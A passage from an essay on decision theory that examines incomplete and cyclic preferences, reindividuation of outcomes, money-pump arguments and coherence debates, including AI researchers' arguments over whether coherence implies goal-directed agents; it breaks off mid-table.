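Petersen calls the general worry "trammelling" and proves that it has limits. If an agent discovers unexpected further choices but no new options, its choices stay as open as before. If new options do appear, some gaps may close in practice. But if the options fall into groups, such as pineapple at various prices and mushroom at various prices, with all options comparable within a group and none comparable across groups, the agent's choice will always remain arbitrary among at least one option from each group. This result assumes transitive preferences, and Petersen left the case that combines unexpected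 choices with chance events for later work.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that this misses the point. Once the agent has settled on a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and what matters in practice is how it acts. Petersen answers that one run of behaviour doesn't reveal a preference. A mule that can't rank hay against water will pick one and walk towards it, and anybody can then predict where it will end up, but in the same position tomorrow it might pick the other. Wentworth is right that an observer who sees this mule choose hay once can't tell it from a mule that prefers hay. The difference would show only if we repeated the choice or slightly improved one of the options.

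### Two people sharing a pizza

Wentworth had another argument, that gaps in preferences would be unstable even if they are not irrational. In 2019 he had defended incomplete preferences with a model of a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Nate Soares, a fellow researcher, changed Wentworth's mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the revised view.

John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third. David ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, since both do, but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

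Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and the seller offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and the seller offers pepperoni. With their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they sign a contract in advance giving up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both gain, because they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom.

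If the pepperoni offers are three times as common as the anchovy offers, the contract would leave David with too little anchovy. John and David can solve this by randomising, with John giving up his veto completely and David giving up his with a probability of one third. They then get anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom for the remaining quarter. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a bargain of this kind is available whenever one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both. Every gap that passes the small-improvement test has this form. They infer that agents with such gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences, and that a utility function fits any preferences that remain stable.

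The paper acknowledges some difficulties. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. The contract may also fail if they disagree about which offers are likely.

Thornley's response focuses on the veto. The pair miss out because they accept only swaps that they strictly prefer, but an agent with a gap in its preferences doesn't have to follow that rule. If it foresees that taking anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can accept the anchovy and then the pepperoni without changing any preference. If it doesn't foresee the offer, it won't notice what it has missed, so it has no incentive to change its preferences. A designer who knew the likely offers might still want to complete the agent's preferences beforehand, but that conclusion is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell's.

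Even a designer might gain nothing by giving an agent a firm preference between two options. Suppose an agent must take pineapple or mushroom, and may then be offered a swap for the other topping plus a penny. Half the time, only agents that took mushroom get the offer, and half the time, only agents that took pineapple do. An agent that takes pineapple with probability p misses the better outcome with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is always 0.5. A firm preference for either topping would change p but not the chance of missing the better outcome.

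A later critic argued that in a world full of chance events, an agent would have to complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated plan. The coin toss supports part of this argument, since the diner has to decide in advance which combinations of answers to avoid. But three of her four plans remain acceptable, and they differ in which slice she takes. Thornley adds that an agent with complete preferences will also sometimes regret how a gamble turned out. In May 2026 a LessWrong contributor was still citing a history-dependent rule like Thornley's as a way to avoid sure losses without having preferences over every possible state of the world.

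### How much ordering the argument supports

How much a reader can conclude depends on the choice rule. With three toppings and no ties, a diner can prefer either topping in each pair or leave the pair unranked, which gives 27 patterns. Banning cycles removes two. If the diner may use Petersen's rule to choose between whole plans, she can keep any of the other 25 without accepting a sure loss. Someone who has a separate reason to require transitivity can reduce the 25 to 19. Getting down to the six complete orderings requires Gustafsson's premises, above all that options no longer available can't affect what it is rational to choose. Even then, a diner who has to rank a previously unranked pair, such as pineapple and mushroom, may place either one higher or call it a tie.

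## Deciding what counts as the same option

All the counts of permitted patterns so far assume that a mushroom slice is the same option in every comparison. The diner could dispute this. She might say that taking mushroom when she could have had onion is one thing, and taking mushroom when she could have had pineapple is another. She then has four options to rank, and her three preferences fit a single ordering:

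mushroom instead of onion > onion > pineapple > mushroom instead of pineapple

The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ordering. The earlier inequalities contradicted each other because u(mushroom) appeared in two of them and had to be the same number both times. Now mushroom can have a different utility in each. The diner would still make the same choices between toppings, but her preferences no longer form a cycle.

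Philosophers call this move fine individuation, or reindividuation. Sometimes the finer description is clearly the better one, although the move looks like a trick when the diner uses it.

### Maurice's holiday

The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Broome, who published it in the early 1990s. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, works through it in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, and he doesn't like being a coward. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured. His preferences form a cycle:

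home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice's reasons are easy to follow, and one of them applies to only one pair. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we count these as two different ways of staying at home, he has an ordering:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

From the new description, we can also work out what Maurice would do if a travel agent offered him all three holidays at once. Staying at home would then mean turning down the mountains, so it would be cowardly, and he would choose Rome. We can't work out what the pizza diner, as first described, would choose if offered every option at once.

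The ordering also commits Maurice to preferences he can never act on. By transitivity, he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, because an offer of mountaineering would make staying at home cowardly.

### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen gave another famous example in 1993, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. A guest chooses between two desserts, and the friend who is hosting eats the other one. Between a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Between an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. So we have another cycle:

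big apple > orange > small apple > big apple

This cycle disappears as soon as we include the friend's dessert in the outcome:

| Desserts available | Outcome chosen | Outcome rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Big apple, orange | Guest has big apple, friend has orange | Guest has orange, friend has big apple |
| Orange, small apple | Guest has orange, friend has small apple | Guest has small apple, friend has orange |
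| Small apple, big apple | Guest has small apple, friend has big apple | Guest has big apple, friend has small apple |

None of the six different outcomes in the table appears in more than one row, so these choices can't form a cycle. The original description left out what the friend eats. That is a fact about the outcome, so we don't have to rely on what the guest says about any feelings.

A description can also separate options that most people would count as the same. Mamou discusses an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme under which "200 people will be saved" to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But most also prefer that same gamble to a programme under which "400 people will die". Anyone who calls this inconsistent is assuming that saving 200 of the 600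 and letting 400 die are the same option. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it does not follow from transitivity.

### A method that removes every cycle

Filipović invents an investor named Herb to show where this can lead. Herb's only objective is a high return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative but likes it when Renault is. Few people would call this sensible. Yet if we split Fiat in two, Herb also has an ordering:

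Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen

The same method works on any preferences. If we label each option with its alternative, three toppings become six options, such as "onion instead of pineapple". Each labelled option appears in only one of the three comparisons, so we can give utility 1 to the option the agent chooses in each comparison and 0 to the one it rejects. This fits all eight patterns of preference without ties, including the two cycles. With ten toppings, labelling produces 90 options and raises the number of coherent patterns from 3,628,800 to all of the roughly 35 trillion.

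The philosopher James Dreier wrote in *Rational preference* (1996) that fine individuation, which means treating options as distinct because of small differences, "threatens to trivialize the axioms". Suppose that someone chooses X over Y on one day, Y over Z on the next, and Z over X on the day after. These choices look cyclic, but the Y of the first day and the Y of the second were available at different times and beside different alternatives. If any difference can make them distinct options, no behaviour can reveal a violation of transitivity.

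In 2018 Rohin Shah used a more general version of this construction in a debate about AI. Let h be everything that has happened to an agent so far, and let a be an action it could take next. The utility function is:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h
U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

In Yudkowsky's three trades, a refusal ends the trading. The diner accepts all three and scores 1 for each, because accepting is what she would in fact do, for a total of 3. If she had refused the first offer, she would have scored 0. By this utility function, her best option was to accept all three trades, even though she paid a penny and ended up with the slice she started with.

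The formula needs a small repair, which another researcher suggested in the comments on Shah's post. Suppose that refusing the opening offer would have led the seller to make five more. The diner could then give up 1 unit by refusing and gain 5 by answering the later offers in her usual way, so the function would favour something she doesn't do. The repair gives her 0 at every step after she departs from her actual behaviour.

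With this repair, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Writers on AI had argued that a very capable machine would look like an expected utility maximiser, and that we should therefore expect it to pursue goals dangerously. Shah replied that the twitching robot looks like a maximiser too, so the conclusion about goals needs other support. Shah later read Dreier's paper and said it already contained basically all of the technical content.

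### Maurice meets the seller

Giving Maurice an ordering of his options might not save him any money. Filipović describes a series of trades that starts with Maurice due to go mountaineering. He pays a little to go to Rome instead, and then a little more to stay at home. The seller then offers him mountaineering. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go mountaineering. He has paid three times for the holiday he started with, even though he has an ordering of the four options.

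Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice had paid for home without cowardice, and the seller took that away by making the last offer. Filipović objects that the seller uses no special knowledge, only Maurice's own preferences. If people with orderings can lose money in this way, the threat of losing money is a poor reason to have an ordering. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Filipović (2023) had already made a similar point, that followers of Hume must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose the money pump as an effective way to justify the axioms.

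I think Broome has the better of this, because the trades rely on Maurice not knowing what is coming. Suppose he is due to go to Rome and faces the upfront money pump, in which he knows all the offers in advance and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the trip to Rome.
2. Swap Rome for mountaineering, free of charge.
3. Swap Rome for staying at home, free of charge.

Someone with truly cyclic preferences would pay the penny, as the pizza diner did, to avoid ending up with mountaineering. Maurice has no reason to pay. By the last offer he would have turned down mountaineering, so staying at home would be cowardly and he would keep Rome. He would therefore turn down mountaineering, since he prefers Rome. If he thinks that staying at home would no longer be cowardly by the last offer, he can decline the first two offers and stay at home, his favourite option, for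 nothing.

The finer description therefore makes a practical difference, because a Maurice who really has the four-part ordering will act differently from someone who really has a cycle, if both know which offers are coming. But we can't use Shah's construction to tell which of them we are watching, because it assigns a suitable utility function to either.

### Broome's requirement of indifference

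David Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate follower of Hume adds that an agent's preferences must still be consistent with each other. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If people may describe their options however they like, consistency rules out nothing. Otherwise, some rule must limit which differences between options they can care about, and such a rule forbids particular preferences.

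Broome suggests two ways to state the rule. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. The other is to allow outcomes to be described in any way, but to require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier.

Both versions give the same verdict on the diner. Suppose the alternative to a mushroom slice is not a justifier. Under the rule about counting, she has only one mushroom option, so her preferences are cyclic again. Under the requirement of indifference, she has two mushroom options but must rank them equally. She violates this requirement because she ranks one first and the other last.

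Maurice has a better defence, as long as staying at home really would be cowardly. For Broome, a justifier is something that changes how good an outcome is, and cowardice makes staying at home worse. But we can count Maurice's preferences as coherent on this basis only if we agree that he would be a coward and that this matters. These are judgements about courage and holidays, and we can't derive them from transitivity.

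Filipović doubts that we can draw the line in a principled way. Suppose Maurice's reason is instead that he would feel silly spending the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains when he had just refused to climb one. We could say that feeling silly makes his evening worse and is therefore a justifier. But then Herb can say the same about the hatred he feels when he buys Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Filipović concludes that Broome would need a list of the feelings that rationality allows.

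This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hoped to apply the requirement without controversy. It is less damaging to Broome's main argument, that consistency has no force until we make some judgement of this kind, because even an unclear list of justifiers involves such a judgement.

### Asking the agent

Dreier wanted to keep Hume's view that any preference is allowed if it fits with the others, so he proposed letting the agent decide which differences matter. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how the one relates to the other. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed but didn't care, he is irrational. If he does care, he should be able to answer hypothetical questions, such as whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying there weren't cowardly. His ordering implies that he would, so if he says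 no, his preferences violate transitivity even under the finer description.

On this approach transitivity rules out some states of mind, although it still doesn't rule out any pattern of choices between pairs of options.

Mamou objects that the question about home and mountaineering doesn't always identify the right people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. She would never prefer home to the mountains, so she fails Maurice's test, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as his. The obvious reply is that she needs a different test, because in her case it is Rome that we should split:

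Rome instead of mountains > mountains > home > Rome instead of home

We should then ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou replies that an agent might have to check every possible comparison of this kind before claiming to be rational, which is a lot to ask when there are many options.

Filipović worries instead that Herb might pass Dreier's test. Herb could sincerely prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and give all the other answers that his ordering implies. But his stated objective is a high return. Fiat shares earn the same return whatever the alternative was, so by his own standard the two Fiat options are one option, and his preferences form a cycle. He can avoid the cycle only by admitting that he also cares what the alternative was. The test identifies someone who is confused about what they want, but not someone who truly wants something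 peculiar, and a follower of Hume wouldn't expect it to.

Mamou proposes leaving the problem to a separate theory. Decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so we can't also use it to assess whether that description is a good one. Maurice is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are all he cares about, but not if cowardice matters to him as well. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. This division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to produce the other theory before we can show that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

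### Fixing the outcomes and resources

Wentworth agrees that we can model any system as a maximiser if we let an outcome be an entire history of the universe, but he thinks this choice of outcomes is trivial. We can learn something from a coherence theorem only after we decide what the outcomes are and which resources are limited.

Wentworth's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to search for food with limited resources. Suppose we treat sugar as the outcome and energy as the resource. A bacterium that uses 3 units of energy to get one grain of sugar, and passes up an identical grain that required only 2, could have had as much sugar for less energy. Wentworth expects the theorems to make real predictions about how bacteria behave, and points out that they might be wrong. Shah's utility function fits whatever the bacterium does, so it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

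Shah largely accepted this. When we study a particular system, what counts as a limited resource is often obvious, and the theorems then have content. Shah was objecting to the more abstract argument that starts only from the claim that a machine is intelligent.

Choosing a resource still involves an assumption about what the agent wants. In the discussion of Shah's post, another commenter imagined a school class running a pretend stock market, where the pupils don't care about the play money and only want to make the prices match funny numbers such as 666. A clever trader could keep taking play money from them. Their trades are incoherent if money is the resource, but the pupils have lost nothing they wanted to keep.

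### Comparing the length of two descriptions

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposes another way to separate the twitching robot from agents that really pursue goals. He counts a system as goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. A very short computer program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that treats the robot as a maximiser has to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one with the highest utility, so it is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, however, is usually easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by tracing through its code by hand.

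If the diner has an ordinary ordering of the ten pizzas, we can describe her preferences in about 22 bits, instead of the 45 needed to list her answer to every comparison. If we label each pizza with the alternative it was offered against, we need a separate 1 or 0 for each comparison, so the saving disappears. The labelled utility function only restates her answers, and we can't write it down until we know them, so we can't use it to predict what she will choose.

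A program's length depends on the programming language. Fernandez notes that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, whatever system we are describing. This is reassuring for complicated systems, but for a simple one that amount could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

Shah objected that the proposal covers too much. Many people without technical knowledge find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but they needn't worry about it taking over the world. This counts against the version of the test that depends on what is easiest for a particular observer. The objection is weaker against the version that looks for the shortest program, since a laptop's owner may not know that program.

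Fernandez's test does not forbid any behaviour. A diner with cyclic preferences can go on choosing as before, and the test only gives us a reason not to describe her as maximising utility. The test also depends on a preference for short descriptions, which does not favour any topping, since "pineapple first" and "mushroom first" are almost the same length.

### Snapshots and whole histories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to find a definition of coherence that would apply to observed behaviour without being trivial. He considered defining it in terms of an agent's preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world, or over trajectories, which are complete histories of the world.

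Suppose the traveller pays $50 for each of the three legs of her trip and ends up back in San Francisco. If her preferences are over states, they are cyclic and she has wasted $150. But she may simply like round trips, which is a preference over trajectories.

Yudkowsky treats the traveller as incoherent, so he seems to have states in mind. But Ngo points out that many reasonable goals are not about states. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot could show whether they had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also care about more than how things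 end up.

Preferences over trajectories allow for all these goals, but also for any other behavior, because only one history happens and we can always suppose that the agent liked it best.

Ngo found that even preferences over states exclude very little without further restrictions:

- An agent that is indifferent between all states is coherent whatever it does. A diner who doesn't care about toppings or pennies could make all three pizza trades without going against any preference.
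- An agent with strange enough beliefs can justify almost anything. The traveller might be convinced that a fortune awaits her at the next stop.
- Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip.

We could deal with these cases by ruling out excessive indifference and unreasonable beliefs, and by ignoring differences that people consider unimportant. But Ngo points out that none of these restrictions comes from the theorems, and that words like "reasonable" and "unimportant" have no mathematical definition. He concludes that formal coherence is a poor tool for predicting what real agents will do.

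One reader replied that the right set of outcomes must lie between states and trajectories, with enough detail to include the thousand-year book but not so much that every foolish journey counts as coherent. Another proposed grouping histories together when no process that shapes agents would be likely to respond to the difference. Two random sequences of twitches would then count as the same outcome, so no utility function could favour the exact sequence that the robot produced. We need evidence about the world, not just the axioms, to learn whether training or competition does make agents care about some outcomes and not others.

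### How little the extra premise has to settle

To say that the diner's preferences form a cycle, we have to assume that a mushroom slice is the same option whether the alternative was onion or pineapple, or at least that she must be indifferent between the two cases. Most people would grant this assumption about pizza. If we assume the same about the other toppings, coherence again allows six of the eight patterns and forbids the two cycles.

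The assumption compares each topping only with itself, and it stays the same if we swap the names "pineapple" and "mushroom" throughout. All six orderings of mushroom, onion and pineapple are therefore still possible.

A stronger premise about which differences count could rule out more orderings. Suppose a critic claims that only nourishment can justify a preference between foods, and that the three slices are equally nourishing. By Broome's requirement, the diner would then have to be indifferent between all three toppings, which leaves only one of the 13 orderings. But that result depends on a claim about what makes food worth wanting, which the critic would have to defend to everyone who thinks that taste matters too.

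## Repairing a cycle

The diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she accepts that a mushroom slice is the same option whatever else was on offer, and that she has to break this cycle. Yudkowsky does not say in the Arbital essay which preference she should drop.

Reversing any one of the three preferences is enough, and each reversal gives a different ordering:

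- If she reverses onion over pineapple, she gets pineapple, mushroom, onion.
- If she reverses pineapple over mushroom, she gets mushroom, onion, pineapple.
- If she reverses mushroom over onion, she gets onion, pineapple, mushroom.

The other three orderings need two reversals each. To rank onion first, mushroom second and pineapple third, for example, she has to reverse her preferences for pineapple over mushroom and for mushroom over onion. Reversing all three preferences only gives her the opposite cycle.

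An obvious rule is to change as few preferences as possible, and it has some justification. Suppose she has a true ranking of the toppings, all six possible rankings were equally likely to be hers, and each of her comparisons independently has an 80% chance of matching the true one. Then each ranking that requires reversing one comparison has about a 27% probability of being the true one, and each that requires reversing two has about 7%. This calculation treats her comparisons as reports of a hidden ranking, with occasional mistakes. If she has no hidden ranking, the rule needs a different justification.

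The rule of least change narrows six orderings to three, and no rule that uses only her preferences and ignores the toppings' names can narrow them further. If we rename onion as pineapple, pineapple as mushroom, and mushroom as onion, her preferences become pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over onion, and onion over pineapple, which are the three she started with. Such a rule must therefore give the same answer before and after the renaming. But the renaming turns "onion, pineapple, mushroom" into "pineapple, mushroom, onion", and it changes every other strict ordering too. The only ordering it leaves unchanged is a tie between all three toppings. So the rule must either leave several orderings open or rank all three toppings equally.

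She could also drop any one of the three preferences without reversing it. If she stops having any view about how mushroom and onion compare, the cycle is gone, although her preferences are still not transitive. Becoming indifferent between them would help less, because a penny can break the tie and start the cycle again.

### Dropping the weakest preference

To choose an ordering, the diner needs more information about her preferences, such as how strong they are. Suppose she would pay up to 3 cents to swap pineapple for onion, 2 cents to swap mushroom for pineapple, and 1 cent to swap onion for mushroom. The table shows which preferences she would have to reverse to reach each ordering, and how much they were worth to her.

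| New ordering | Preferences reversed | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Onion, pineapple, mushroom | Mushroom over onion | 1 cent |
| Mushroom, onion, pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom | 2 cents |
| Pineapple, mushroom, onion | Onion over pineapple | 3 cents |
| Onion, mushroom, pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over onion | 3 cents |
| Pineapple, onion, mushroom | Onion over pineapple, mushroom over onion | 4 cents |
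| Mushroom, pineapple, onion | Onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom | 5 cents |

If she drops her weakest preference, her ordering becomes onion, pineapple, mushroom. This result depends on the strengths of her own preferences. A diner who would pay 1 cent for onion over pineapple and 3 cents for mushroom over onion would put pineapple first under the same rule.

The rule is also an extra premise, which she could reject without being incoherent. The amounts she would pay also conflict. Onion is worth 3 cents more to her than pineapple, and pineapple 2 cents more than mushroom, so onion should be worth 5 cents more than mushroom. Instead, she would pay 1 cent to get mushroom rather than onion. The amounts around the cycle add up to 6 cents, but in a consistent set of values they would add up to zero. If she changes only her weakest preference, she has to shift it by 6 cents, from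 paying 1 cent for mushroom over onion to paying 5 cents for onion over mushroom. Changing only her strongest preference would also take a shift of 6 cents, so by this measure the weakest preference is no easier to change than the others.

She might prefer to spread the change evenly, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes. Taking 2 cents off each amount still leaves onion first, worth 1 cent more than either pineapple or mushroom, which now tie.

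The two rules can also give different strict rankings. Suppose she would pay 6 cents for onion over pineapple instead of 3. The amounts now total 9 cents, so she subtracts 3 from each and ends with onion, mushroom, pineapple. That ordering reverses two of her preferences, so the rule of least change had excluded it. Dropping the weakest preference still gives onion, pineapple, mushroom. Both rules use the same payments, and transitivity gives no reason to prefer either.

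Strength may also be the wrong criterion. If she prefers onion to pineapple because she misread the label and thinks the pineapple is a week old, that is the preference to revise, even if it is her strongest.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

So far the diner has been free to revise any of her preferences. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence requirements always leave that freedom. The dispute is about where the word "requires" goes:

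- **Wide scope.** Rationality requires that, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Narrow scope.** If you prefer A to B and B to C, rationality requires you to prefer A to C.

John Broome is the best-known defender of the wide-scope view, on which the requirement forbids a combination of attitudes and a person can comply by changing any of them. The usual argument for this view is that the narrow-scope version can require people to form a bad preference because they already have other bad ones. Suppose someone prefers arson to burglary and burglary to honest work. The narrow-scope reading requires this person to prefer arson to honest work, whereas on the wide-scope reading they can comply by no longer preferring burglary to honest work.

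The narrow-scope version requires specific preferences, but it doesn't help the diner choose among her three repairs, because it requires her to reverse all three of her preferences. She prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, so it requires her to prefer onion to mushroom. She also prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, so it requires her to prefer pineapple to onion. Finally, she prefers mushroom to onion and onion to pineapple, so it requires her to prefer mushroom to pineapple. If she met all three requirements, she would have the opposite cycle.

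If she obeys only one of the demands, by dropping the preference it contradicts, the other two no longer apply, because each depended on that preference. She can begin with any of the three. The narrow-scope view therefore allows the same three one-step repairs of a cycle as the wide-scope view, and neither view determines which she should choose.

### Kolodny's challenge

The philosopher Niko Kolodny attacked the wide-scope view in 2005, and then questioned whether anyone has a reason to be coherent at all.

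Kolodny's objection to wide scope concerns the direction of reasoning. Suppose the diner believes that she has conclusive reason to avoid mushrooms, because they make her ill, but she still intends to order them. She can reason from the belief to giving up the intention, but giving up the belief because of the intention would be wishful thinking. Either change would satisfy a wide-scope requirement. He concluded that many requirements specify which attitude to revise, and so have narrow scope.

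Broome's side can reply that a requirement on how attitudes fit together isn't meant to describe how to move from one set of attitudes to another, and that separate rules about reasoning can rule out wishful thinking. Whoever is right about the illness, the pizza cycle has no set direction of revision. None of her three comparisons is one the others depend on, so she could keep any two and revise the third.

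Kolodny raised a deeper doubt about whether someone with conflicting attitudes has any reason to make them fit, apart from the reasons for and against each attitude. He compared coherence for its own sake to mental tidiness, and found it odd to rank tidiness with pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having. He also explained why incoherence seems wrong anyway. If I believe both that a train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten, my evidence can't adequately support both beliefs. My mistake is to hold a belief without enough evidence, and we don't need to mention the clash between the two beliefs to explain what is wrong.

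This explanation works much less well for pizza than for trains. No evidence shows that one topping is really better, so it seems that the diner may prefer either topping in any pair. In that case each of her three preferences is permissible by itself, and we can't blame the cycle on an unsupported one. Someone who follows Kolodny must then say either that the cycle is harmless in itself or that the problem is its effects, such as the lost penny. Grace similarly doubted whether the diner has any reason to reform, but started from the diner's own preferences.

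Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason. Michael Bratman argues that people have reason to govern their own lives, and that they can't do so if their intentions pull in different directions. On this account, the diner would have no settled view of what she wants when all three pizzas are in front of her. Alex Worsnip argues that coherence requirements give people reasons to exclude incoherent combinations from the possible answers they consider when deliberating. Broome believes there is reason to be rational but admits he has no proof.

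Bratman's reply seems the most promising for preferences, because it identifies something the diner can't do while her cycle lasts. But it depends on her wanting to govern her own life, or having reason to, and transitivity alone doesn't give her that desire or reason. She would also govern her life equally well whether she ranked pineapple or onion first.

### How Savage changed his mind

Even a diner who has decided which preference to give up may find it hard to do so by reasoning. Broome describes reasoning as calling some attitudes to mind and forming a new one based on them. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that on this account reasoning can add attitudes but can't remove them.

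The diner can think, "Rather onion than pineapple, and rather pineapple than mushroom, so rather onion than mushroom." This gives her a new preference but doesn't remove her old one for mushroom over onion. If she reasons the same way from the other pairs of preferences, she ends up with six preferences, one in each direction for every pair of toppings. Something other than reasoning has to remove some of them.

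In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage wrote that noticing cyclic preferences in himself made him uncomfortable in much the same way as noticing contradictory beliefs. He had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences, and when he looked at them together he found that at least one was "not a preference at all". He didn't say which one, or give a rule for finding it.

He was more specific about the Allais choices. At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Allais used a lunch break to present him with two pairs of gambles. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which broke one of his own axioms. He later rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

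| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either pair. If one of the first 11 comes up, both pairs offer the same choice. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and gave up his preference for Gamble 4. He said he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

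His axiom didn't tell him which answer to change. He said that he settled the matter by consulting his "purely personal taste".

Dietrich and colleagues doubt that Savage ever explained why the abandoned preference was the mistaken one. His only illustration is a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage called the temptation an error. But the man could also conclude that he had been too stingy about radios, and Savage gave no reason for trusting one comparison over the other.

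Economists who design "nudges", which steer people towards certain choices without forbidding others, often assume that people who choose inconsistently have consistent true preferences underneath. But a cycle isn't enough to show which choice to correct, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, so the economist has to find a mistake in how the person formed one particular preference.

### People who resist

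Savage had spent years on his axioms, so he was unusually easy to persuade. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested 29 other people. They gave them a hypothetical version of the Allais choices, showed each of them an argument against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common response. Most of those who had made Allais's choices kept both preferences and did not agree that they had made a mistake.

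When economists repeated the test with 147 subjects and real payments, the arguments persuaded people in both directions. At first, 60 subjects broke the axiom, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading a case for doing so. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading a case for Allais's choices, so the total breaking it went from 60 to 61.

Losing money may persuade people more than reading an argument does. Psychologists discovered that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down, a pattern called preference reversal. In one recorded interview, a subject preferred bet B to bet A but valued A at 550 points and B at only 400. This is a cycle like the diner's, because the subject ranks B above A, A above 500 points, and 500 points above B. An experimenter could sell the subject A for 550 points, swap it for B, buy B back for 400, and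 keep the 150-point difference. The experimenter pressed the subject to lower the price of A, but the subject objected that this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made such trades with their subjects. Three rounds were enough to remove the reversals. So people who keep losing money do change something, whether or not they think their old preferences were mistaken. But a subject can't identify the mistake from the losses alone, because lowering the price of A, raising the price of B, or choosing A over B would each stop them.

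### People who choose a rule and then break it

When an experimenter explains an axiom and then asks people to reconsider, they may agree out of politeness. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this by first asking subjects which rules they wanted to follow, before the subjects had broken any. There were 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

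Subjects saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. They could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. Most subjects (83%) accepted transitivity. Only 11% accepted the opposite rule, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A, so they weren't just accepting every rule.

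The subjects then chose between real gambles, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke it at least once. Each time this happened, the screen showed the rule beside the choices that conflicted with it. Subjects could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Rule broken | Cases | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
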